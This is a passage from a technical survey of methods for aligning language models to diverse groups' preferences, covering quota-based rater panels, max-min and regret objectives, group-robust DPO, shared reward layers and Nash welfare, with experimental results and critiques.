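The target population was US adults, and the panel had quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The targets for religion came from a Pew survey and the others from US census data. A category with a share $p$ of US adults had to make up between $0.9p$ and $1.1p$ of the panel, though "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no limits. The largest panel that met these limits had 145 of the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the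 right number of women and the right number of Black members but the wrong number of Black women.

Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns a probability to each of them so as to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Two people with identical attributes have the same chance. If $\Pr(S)$ is the probability of drawing panel $S$, then person $i$ has a selection probability of

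$$q_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \Pr(S), \qquad \sum_i q_i = 145.$$

The average $q_i$ is about 10%. People whose attributes are rarer in PRISM than in the US population are more likely to be selected than people whose attributes are overrepresented.

Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, while the Soft Panel method keeps everybody and weights each person by their selection probability:

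$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(\theta \mid S) = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i\in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i} q_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

Here $L_i$ is person $i$'s average DPO loss, as before, so neither method gives more influence to people who made more comparisons. Person $i$'s loss enters the Hard Panel formula with probability $q_i$. The Hard Panel loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, therefore equals the Soft Panel loss.

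Sana and colleagues applied these methods to three base models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared five versions of each: the unmodified base model, ordinary DPO on all of PRISM, DPO on PRISM's own US-representative subset, the Hard Panel and the Soft Panel. They used every pair of answers from the same conversation turn that the rater had scored differently. Every training run had 3,538 steps.

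| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 judged the five models against a constitution, a set of 75 principles for AI behaviour from a 2024 project by Huang and colleagues. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, had proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. For each principle, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions and ranked the models' answers to each one from best to worst. It ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers in a new random order each time, giving 15,000 rankings for each model size.

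### The ranking and the size of the effects

The table shows the average number of rival models that each model beat in a ranking, from 0 to 4. A score of 2 is average.

| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Base model | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

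The order was the same at all three model sizes, and five other methods of combining the rankings largely agreed with it. In direct comparisons at 8B, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time and the model trained on the US-representative subset 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Changing the weights on the same data therefore had a small effect, much smaller than the effect of restricting the data to a few hundred people or fewer.

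Sana and colleagues say that the panels' advantage grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over unweighted PRISM grew from 0.04 to 0.08 points, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US-representative subset grew from 0.16 to 0.34. But the Hard Panel's lead over unweighted PRISM was 0.49 at 1B, 0.56 at 3B and 0.53 at 8B, with no clear trend. Its lead over the US-representative subset grew partly because the subset's own lead over unweighted PRISM fell from 0.33 to 0.19.

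### Why the Hard Panel may have won

The Soft Panel result is evidence against the natural explanation for the Hard Panel's lead, that training on a representative panel gives a model representative values. Both methods have the same objective on average, so if representativeness explained the lead, the Soft Panel should have come close to the Hard Panel. But at 8B it trailed by 0.45 points, about six times the 0.08-point gap between the Soft Panel and unweighted PRISM.

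One possible explanation is chance. Sana and colleagues drew a single panel, and another might have produced a model closer to the Soft Panel's. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so the intervals don't account for the choice of panel or the randomness of training. Training on ten panels and reporting how much the results vary would show how much the finding depends on these 145 people.

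The amount of data could also explain the Hard Panel's lead. All runs had the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-PRISM model only twice. A model can learn its data more thoroughly through repetition, and 145 people contradict one another on fewer points than 1,394 do. The two models trained on smaller datasets also moved further from the base model. To check whether this mattered, Sana and colleagues retrained the 8B models on the Hard Panel and the US-representative subset with about 40% fewer steps, so that they moved about as far as the others. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US-representative subset shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32.

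The size of the updates is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but the shortened Hard Panel run still passed through its data about 12 times. Sana and colleagues did not train a control model on 145 raters drawn at random from PRISM, without quotas. If that model matched the Hard Panel, the advantage would come from using a small sample, and the quotas would have contributed little. They also did not train on all of PRISM with equal weight per person, so even the Soft Panel's small lead could come partly from dividing by $N_i$. The effect of that division is probably minor, since raters averaged around 40 comparisons in every condition.

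The test also uses principles that US adults wrote, so a panel matched to US adults should do well on it, and it can't show whether the model serves Kenyans or Chileans any better or worse. The results aren't broken down by group for Americans either. But only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study. Another 27 came from the UK and the rest from other countries, so a South African Christian can fill a quota place meant for an American Christian. The US-representative subset is closer in nationality to the people who wrote the constitution, but its model ranked lower. The Hard Panel may have benefited from its quotas for religion, education, employment and marital status, since PRISM's US sample was matched only on age, ethnicity and gender. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN's even treatment of rare and similar people may have helped, and say that separating these mechanisms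 needs further work.

Finally, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well (average Kendall's tau 0.78), which shows that it is consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. Answer length had little influence, as the longer answer won 53.7% of the time. Every training set produced a model that beat the base model, which had no previous training as an assistant. The scores therefore probably reflect general quality as well as values, since a better-trained chatbot would do well on almost any list of principles.

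### Population shares without group labels

Quotas and weights require developers to know who the annotators are. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each group a share of the model's answers in proportion to its size without that information. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first, so a group's population share $w_k$ is the share of people whose favourite is response $k$. In a population-proportional policy, a response that 30% of people like best would appear about 30% of the time. The policy doesn't average people's utilities.

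Anonymous comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Everyone whose favourite is response $k$ picks it over any alternative, so $w_k$ can't exceed the lowest win rate of $k$ against any other response. If $p(k,c)$ is the share of comparisons with $c$ that $k$ wins, the upper limit and the resulting policy are

$$u_k = \min_{c\neq k} p(k,c), \qquad \pi(k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_c u_c}.$$

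Suppose 50% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. The lowest win rate against any other response is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of 42%, 42% and 17%, while the groups' true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. People who like B best get more than their share because B is everyone else's second choice.

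Kim and colleagues measure success by the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its true share. In this example, the lowest ratio is 0.83, for A and C. With two responses, the method recovers the shares exactly. With many responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee a high ratio. If every response wins half its comparisons, the data could come from a population with evenly spread favourites, or from one in which half the people rank one response first and the other half rank it last.

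The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under a pooled reward, a group that misreports may be able to make its favourite the only answer. Under this method, a group with share $w_k$ can't raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+w_k)/2$, which is 60% for a group with a 20% share. An extra setting moves the policy towards responses with the highest $u_k$, which raises its win rate but makes it less proportional.

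The experiments include no real demographic groups. In the table, proportionality is the lowest ratio just described. The first row gives the win rate against a random choice of film, and the other rows give it against the untrained language model. The pooled method is RLHF for films and DPO in the other rows.

| Experiment | Who the groups are | Proportional policy: win rate | Proportional policy: proportionality | Pooled: win rate | Pooled: proportionality |
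|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | 1,297 real people, grouped by favourite film | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 10 colours | 1,000 simulated people, grouped by favourite colour | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise of answers | "Elementary school student" (80%) and "PhD student" (20%), played by GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style of answers | "Friendly" (80%) and "unfriendly" (20%), played by GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

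The film test used rankings from real people, but it did not involve training a language model. For the other three tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Of these, the colour experiment shows the trade-off most clearly, because the researchers could read the probability of each colour directly from the model. Even there, the least-served group got only 9% of its proportional share.

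GPT-4.1 wrote both groups' preferred answers to the 52,000 prompts about expertise and style, and later classified the trained model's answers. Kim and colleagues say that errors in this classification obscured the effect of their method. If the 20% group was the under-served one, a ratio of 0.50 means that about 10% of the proportional policy's answers were in the unfriendly style, compared with 7.6% after pooled training with DPO. For expertise, the figures are 2.9% and 2.6%, so the proportional policy served the simulated PhD students hardly better than DPO did.

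## Max-min training and the worst-served group

Max-min training adjusts each group's weight so that the group the model currently serves worst has the most influence on the next update, whereas an averaged objective keeps the weights fixed. Researchers have defined "worst" by reward, training loss or regret, and these definitions can favour opposite groups.

### The training loop

Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for data that record who made each comparison but not which group the person belongs to. Developers first choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They then assign every annotator $h$ to the group whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices,

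$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in \mathcal{D}_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of comparisons the annotator made. Next they refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it, and they repeat both steps until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with hidden categories. Developers who already know the groups can skip it and fit one reward model per group.

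Sorting people this way takes many comparisons per person if the groups differ only mildly. Suppose one group picks the more formal response 60% of the time and the other 40%. Even with correct reward models, using 20 comparisons per person would put nearly one annotator in five in the wrong group.

The second stage trains the policy. In each round, the current policy generates responses, each group's reward model scores them, and the algorithm selects the group with the lowest average score. A reinforcement-learning update then adjusts the policy to increase that group's reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The lowest-scoring group may change after an update, so the algorithm repeats the selection every round.

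Suppose there are only two responses. Group A gets a utility of 1 from $a$ and 0 from $b$, while group B gets 0.6 from $b$ and 0 from $a$. A policy that picks each response half the time gives A an average utility of 0.5 and B 0.3, so the updates favour B. They raise the probability of $b$ to 62.5%, where both groups average 0.375 and any further change would leave one of them worse off.

Max-min training can also be seen as maximizing a weighted average of rewards, with the weights determined by the training. In the example, the weights are 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B, and no policy has a weighted average above 0.375. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, give the general result that maximizing the lowest reward is the same as maximizing a weighted average, using the weights that make the highest attainable average as low as possible.

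### Reward, loss and regret

In the example, group B cares less about the outcome than group A but gets its favourite response more often. Other definitions of the worst-served group lead to different policies.

A group's regret is the utility it loses compared with its best policy. When the policy picks each response half the time, A's regret is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so a rule that minimizes the largest regret favours A. A loss-based rule instead fits one shared score and minimizes the higher of the two groups' training losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A picks $a$ 73% of the time and B picks it 35% of the time. The higher loss is smallest when the two responses have equal scores, so a policy that started at 50% stays there.

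| Rule | Probability of $a$ | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest reward | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Minimize the highest training loss | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The loss-based rule would give the same result for any two groups whose majorities prefer opposite responses, however strongly each group feels.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for using regret with a more extreme example. One user values three responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Max-min picks the third response, which raises the first user's utility by 0.01 compared with the second response but lowers the other user's by 9. Minimizing the largest regret picks the second response.

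They also argue that a group's zero point, which comparisons don't determine, can change which group has the lowest reward but doesn't affect regret, though multiplying one group's utilities by a constant does. A weakness of regret is that developers have to estimate the best policy for each group. If they have little data on a group, the policy they train for it may be poor, which would make the group's regret look smaller than it is.

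### A lower bound and groups made to order

The case for max-min training in 2024 started from a theorem about pooled training. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much a group loses under a policy trained on one reward for everybody, compared with a policy trained on the group's own reward. For group $u$, they proved that this gap is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

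Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, and $\epsilon_u$ measures how much further the group's choices are from some other group's than any third group's are. The other symbols are constants of the reward model and the training objective.

With two groups, $\epsilon_u$ is the same for both, so in an 80/20 population the minority's bound is four times the majority's. Shrinking the minority from 20% to 1% raises its bound by only about a quarter, so for small groups, how distinctive their preferences are matters more than their exact size. The proof outline squares the reward mismatch, which would suggest that $\epsilon_u$ and $1-\eta_u$ should be squared in the bound. Either way, the bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

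The theorem supports max-min training less than it may seem to. It compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group. When groups disagree, any policy that gives everyone the same answers, including a max-min policy, falls short of that standard. The theorem supports giving different groups different answers at least as strongly as it supports max-min training.

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They constructed a majority (80%) that preferred positive reviews and a minority (20%) that preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups. The experiment shows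 that pooled training can miss an easy compromise, but it doesn't test what happens when satisfying one group makes the other worse off.

The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who followed written preferences. It used three pairs of groups, with 40 simulated users in each group. The sorting step put every user in the right group after four rounds. The researchers also trained single reward models on data with different proportions of the two groups in one pair. With equal proportions, the model predicted 67% of group A's choices and 70% of group B's. When A outnumbered B by two to one, accuracy for B fell to 49%, below chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for A was about 72% in both cases.

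The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, when judging by each group's preferences.

| Pair | Group | Max-min | Pooled, A and B equal | Pooled, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1 | B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2 | B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
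| 3 | B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one pooled models, max-min training raised group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points. Group A's win rate fell by no more than about one point, even compared with the best pooled model for that group at any ratio.

However, the max-min models apparently learned from equal numbers of A and B users, so it is fairer to compare them with the pooled models trained on equal numbers. Group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points over those models. The test had only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once, so most of these gains could be due to chance. Neither experiment used demographic groups.

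### Weighting countries by their training loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies the worst-group idea to DPO, which has no separate reward to minimize over. Each comparison carries a known group label. At every step, the algorithm draws a comparison from some group $g$, computes its loss $\ell$, and updates the group's weight:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

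where $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from group $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and multiplies the model's own update by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for the fact that small groups come up less often.

The weights depend on the accumulated loss, so small differences add up. If one group's loss stays 0.2 above another's for 1,000 steps, with $\eta = 0.01$, its weight relative to the other group's grows by a factor of about 7.4. The extra weight should normally bring the group's loss down, and the weights stop moving apart once the losses are equal. If the loss can't fall that far, the weight keeps growing.

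The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, unlike MaxMin-RLHF, so the model can give Nigerians and Japanese people different answers. A policy with unlimited capacity could serve each group perfectly, and the paper's analysis finds that the same policy would then be best under both the worst-group and the ordinary objective. The weights matter only because a real model has limited capacity and data, so training that favors one group can leave another worse served even though they don't have to share an answer.

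To test the method on real opinions, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. For each question, they treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another answer, chosen at random, as the rejected one. They trained with a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and compared ordinary training with the group-weighted version over five runs.

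Averaged over the runs, the group-weighted version had a lower worst-group loss on test questions and a higher worst-group accuracy (the share of answer pairs ranked correctly). It also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups and fell for the other three. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Both groups were behind before preference training began, probably because the base model represented their opinions poorly, not because they had too few comparisons.

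The experiment protects only each country's most common opinion. If 40% of Egyptians choose one answer and 35% another, the first answer wins every comparison it appears in, and the data don't show that anyone disagreed. The paper also acknowledges that the worst-group objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. The method has a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average, but the paper leaves open how to choose it. A welfare floor, which guarantees each group a minimum and maximizes something else beyond it, is another way to limit the loss in average performance.

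### Mixing finished policies

Max-min training with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models and repeated updates. Some researchers instead train one policy per group and then combine the policies.

Wang and colleagues start from the problem that if one group's scores are lower than everyone else's for every response, that group largely determines the max-min policy. They therefore subtract from each group's reward

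$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r_k(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

which is the highest value of reward minus drift penalty that any policy could reach for the group. What remains of group $k$'s objective is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for that group alone. Max-min on these rewards therefore finds the policy whose largest divergence from any group's own policy is as small as possible, so it is in effect a regret rule. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' policies,

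$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

and developers only have to find the weights $\lambda_k$. If one group's own policy picks the first of two responses 90% of the time and the other group's picks it 30% of the time, the combined policy picks it 64% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues combine policies by drawing one at random with chosen probabilities. They also sort annotators into groups without using group labels, but they split each person between groups in proportion to how well each group's policy explains the person's choices. They then train each group's policy with DPO, weighting every comparison by its annotator's share in the group.

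Chidambaram and colleagues don't need reward models to calculate regret, because the DPO formula gives each group's reward as $\beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a term that cancels. In the example with the 90% and 30% policies, if the starting model picks each response half the time, the first group's regret under the second group's policy is 1.32 (in units of $\beta$), and the second group's regret under the first group's policy is 0.51. Drawing the first group's policy 72% of the time and the second group's otherwise gives both groups a regret of 0.37. The combined policy picks the first response 73% of the time, compared with 64% under the geometric mean. It is higher because their definition of regret leaves out the drift penalty, which gives more influence to the group with the stronger preference.

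The evidence for both methods comes from constructed preferences. The 2024 version of the regret paper used a simulation with 200 annotators in groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, who chose among three responses. It reports that the method produced equitable policies. However, everyone in a group had the same preferences, which makes the groups easier to find than they would be among real annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2026 with the same two stages. Wang and colleagues balanced positive sentiment against brevity in a 3-billion-parameter model, and three qualities of a helpful assistant in a 7-billion-parameter one. They report results similar to or better than those of MaxMin-RLHF while using much less computation.

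### Groups with little data

MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) argue that this wastes information, because groups that disagree on some things still agree on many others. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities, the minority's score fell. Max-min training brought the minority near parity with the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the data, as it had in the original experiment.

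Their alternative splits the reward model into a shared layer $B$ and a short list of weights $w_u$ for each group. The shared layer, fitted on everyone's comparisons, turns each response into a small number of features. The group's weights apply to those features, so its reward parameters are $Bw_u$. In their analysis, the error bound for a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group's part. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that could make the bound about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

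The tests used film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the reviews task, the majority preferred short reviews, while the minority's preference gave 70% weight to positivity and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics task, the majority cared mostly about brevity, and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The table gives the minority's win rate against a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, so a policy that matched this ideal would score 50%.

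| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The shared layer did better in every comparison on reviews, by 1 to 8 points, and did better in mathematics by 10 to 20 points when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. Separate rewards did better in mathematics when the minority supplied 15% or 20%. This makes sense because a shared layer helps a group with little data of its own but can blur the preferences of a group that has enough.

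The mathematics results are also erratic. With separate rewards, the minority did much worse at 5% than at 1%, although it had five times as much data. The minority's average scores follow the same pattern, and their stated errors are too small to explain it, so differences between training runs probably matter a lot. The results table gives only the minority's scores, so it doesn't show how much the shared layer lowered the majority's.

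### Why a group comes last

A group can be worst off because the model serves it badly, because its choices are hard to predict, or because it has few annotators. Max-min training gives the group extra weight in all three cases, but this reliably helps only in the first.

A model that perfectly predicts how often a group's members pick their favourite response has a loss of 0.33 if they pick it 90% of the time, and 0.69 if they pick it only 55% of the time. A loss-based rule will treat the second group as badly served, even though no model could do better, and take training away from groups that could still gain. Comparing each group's loss with its lowest possible loss would avoid this, but requires an estimate of how consistent the group's members are.

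Reward-based rules have a related problem. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, for their linear reward model, that the group with the lowest reward under max-min is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most widely over the responses. Such a group has weak preferences. The result can't hold for rewards in general, because moving the zero point of a group's reward scale can change its rank without changing its ideal policy. Still, it suggests that a max-min rule may prioritize people who hardly mind which answer they get, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' three-response example.

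Chance can also put a small group last, as it may have done in the audit of reward models on PRISM. Suppose a reward model agrees with each of five groups 60% of the time, and four groups have 1,000 test comparisons each while the fifth has 50. The fifth group will appear worst about 41% of the time, compared with 20% if all groups were the same size. It will also appear best about 41% of the time, and a max-min rule would then neglect it for no good reason. Training losses can make a small group look better served than it is, because a large model can memorize the group's comparisons. The group's training loss and weight then fall, while the model still predicts badly for members whose comparisons it hasn't seen.

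Developers can partly separate these cases by holding out some members of each group and watching the group's result as its weight rises. If the result improves for the held-out members, the group was poorly served. If it improves only for the members used in training, the group has too few annotators. If neither result changes, the group's choices may be nearly unpredictable, or the model may lack the knowledge or capacity to fit them.

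### Giving groups different answers

A system that knows which groups its users belong to doesn't have to find one compromise for everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose GLHF, which learns a separate probability distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the distributions for their groups. They tested it on the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They measured distortion, which is the welfare a group would get from the best single distribution for it divided by the welfare it actually gets, so 1 matches that benchmark and higher values are worse. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning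 from human feedback, which looks for one distribution that no other beats in comparisons across the whole population. Giving everyone a random coffee scored 1.12. This was better than both methods that learned a single distribution for everybody, because they raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, with ratings generated by a language model, GLHF scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a language model.

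## Nash welfare and its zero point

In a max-min update, only the worst-off group influences the policy. Nash welfare also favours badly off groups, but every group keeps some influence.

### Weights that follow utility

Maximizing a product of utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $d_g$ for group $g$'s zero point, the next update follows the direction

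$$\nabla_\theta \sum_g \log(U_g-d_g) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{1}{U_g-d_g}\,\nabla_\theta U_g .$$

Each group's weight is therefore the inverse of its current utility, measured from its zero point. Developers could keep the training loop of MaxMin-RLHF and change one step, dividing every group's reward by that group's current average instead of selecting the group with the lowest average score.

In the four-policy example, policy W gives group A a utility of 0.85 and group B 0.35. In a Nash update at W, B has 71% of the weight, compared with 50% under the equal-group average and 100% under max-min. At policy Y, where the utilities are 0.65 and 0.50, B's weight is 57%. For other members of the isoelastic family, group $g$'s weight is proportional to $U_g^{\,p-1}$, so at $p=-1$ B would have 86% of the weight at W.

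Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the logarithmic form is also known as proportional fairness. The two-response example from max-min training, in which A gets 1 from response $a$ and B gets 0.6 from $b$, shows why. If the policy picks $a$ with probability $q$, the product of the two groups' expected rewards is $0.6\,q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 50\%$. The equal-group average always picks $a$, and max-min picks it 37.5% of the time. If A makes up 80% of the population and the product is taken over people instead of groups, the best probability is 80%. The policy then picks each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size, which is also the aim of the population-proportional policies of Kim and colleagues.

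Brodkey and colleagues used Nash learning from human feedback as a baseline. Despite its name, this method doesn't maximize a product of utilities.

### No common scale

Halving the unit used to measure group B's utilities doubles every number for B. The table shows which policy each rule picks after that change, and which it picks if A's zero point moves from 0 to 0.5 instead.

| Rule | Original utilities | B's utilities doubled | A's zero point at 0.5 |
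|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weighted average | X | W | X |
| Equal-group average | W | Z | W |
| Nash welfare | Y | Y | W |
| Max-min | Z | W | W |

Under the equal-group average, moving from Y to Z now raises B's utility by 0.10 instead of 0.05, which outweighs A's loss of 0.09. Max-min shifts toward A instead and picks W, because the doubled numbers make B look better off than A under Y and Z. Under Nash welfare, doubling B's utilities doubles all four products, so their order does not change.

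Zhong and colleagues show that Nash welfare is the only rule in the isoelastic family whose choice never changes when one party's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. They also show that the average is the only one whose choice never changes when a constant is added to one party's utilities.

Averaging Bradley-Terry utilities gives extra influence to people who choose more consistently. A Nash product removes this extra influence, as long as the zero point is an actual outcome whose utility scales with the others.

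The drawback is that Nash welfare discards the difference in scale even when B's numbers are larger because the subject matters more to B. A group that barely prefers one answer to another therefore counts as much as one that cares intensely. How strongly a group feels about one prompt compared with another still affects the result. If B cares far more about medical answers than about cooking answers, a Nash-optimal policy will tend to give B's preferred answers on medicine and A's on cooking.

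### Choosing the zero

With A's zero point at 0.5, A's utility counts as 0.35 under W and 0.15 under Y. The products are 0.123 for W and 0.075 for Y, so Nash welfare switches from Y to W. Any zero point for A between about 0.18 and 0.81 also leads to W. Raising B's zero point above about 0.19 instead moves the choice from Y to Z. Raising a group's zero point helps that group, because the same utility then counts as a smaller gain and gets more weight.

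Comparisons show how much each person prefers one outcome to another, but not where the zero point lies. Once developers name an outcome as the zero point, they can calculate everybody's gains from it. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the failed agreement in Nash's bargaining problem, and the possible zero points lead to different results.

One option is to use the starting model as the zero point. Nash welfare then allows only policies that leave every group better off than before training, which sets a welfare floor. But a group that the starting model already serves well keeps its advantage, as A does in the table when its zero point is 0.5.

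Wojtowicz and colleagues set each group's zero point at the utility it would get from a coin toss between responses. In the two-response example, no policy does better than a coin toss for both groups, so the product of their gains is never positive and the rule cannot select a policy. This is less of a problem over many prompts, because a policy can favor each group on the prompts that matter more to it.

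Gains close to zero also make the weights unstable. If B's estimated gain is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, its weight could plausibly range from 12.5 to 50. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so Nash welfare shares some of max-min's sensitivity to chance.

Some datasets contain more than comparisons between responses. The lower end of PRISM's rating slider is labelled "Terrible", and CoVal participants could mark responses as unacceptable. Either label could serve as a zero point if people used it in the same way, which is doubtful for the slider.

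### The DeepMind experiment of 2022

In their study of consensus statements, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind had people rate the statements that averaging, Nash welfare and max-min selected.

The researchers started from 152 handwritten questions about British policy and had their language model, Chinchilla, write 3,500 more. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 2,922 questions, including one about whether to lower speed limits. They used 2,320 for training and held out the rest, including 302 on topics absent from training.

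Across training and evaluation, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups of four or five. Each participant first rated a one-sided statement of the question, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and then had five minutes to write an opinion. The model then wrote candidate statements, sometimes with one or two of the group's opinions left out. Participants rated each candidate for agreement and quality on seven-point scales, and did so twice. The researchers dropped about a third of the participants because their two sets of ratings didn't match well.

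The reward model that predicted each member's agreement learned from 10,434 pairs of ratings that differed by more than one point. While collecting training data, the researchers varied the welfare function at random, so that the models would work with any rule between averaging and max-min.

The main evaluations used averaging. People preferred the selected statements to statements from the same model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On about half of the questions, a group's members disagreed about the one-sided statement. In 41% of those cases, everyone in the group at least mildly agreed with a model statement. Members whose opinions the model hadn't seen agreed 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, so the statements depended on the particular group.

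The researchers selected statements with each of the three welfare functions, had participants rate them, and calculated all three kinds of welfare from the actual ratings. If the choice of rule mattered, the statements each rule selected should have scored highest on that rule's own measure, but this was not true for any of the three rules. The only difference whose confidence interval excluded chance was in the opposite direction, with statements selected by averaging having higher minimum agreement than those selected by max-min.

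Bakker and colleagues suggest that the other rules added little because averaging already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters. Their main results support this, since statements selected by averaging also had higher minimum agreement than every baseline.

Prediction error may partly explain why max-min did worse even on its own measure. If errors are independent, the average of five predictions has an error about 0.45 times as large as that of a single prediction. The lowest of five has an error about 0.67 times as large when the true values are equal. Max-min therefore chose among the 16 candidates using a noisier score than the average.

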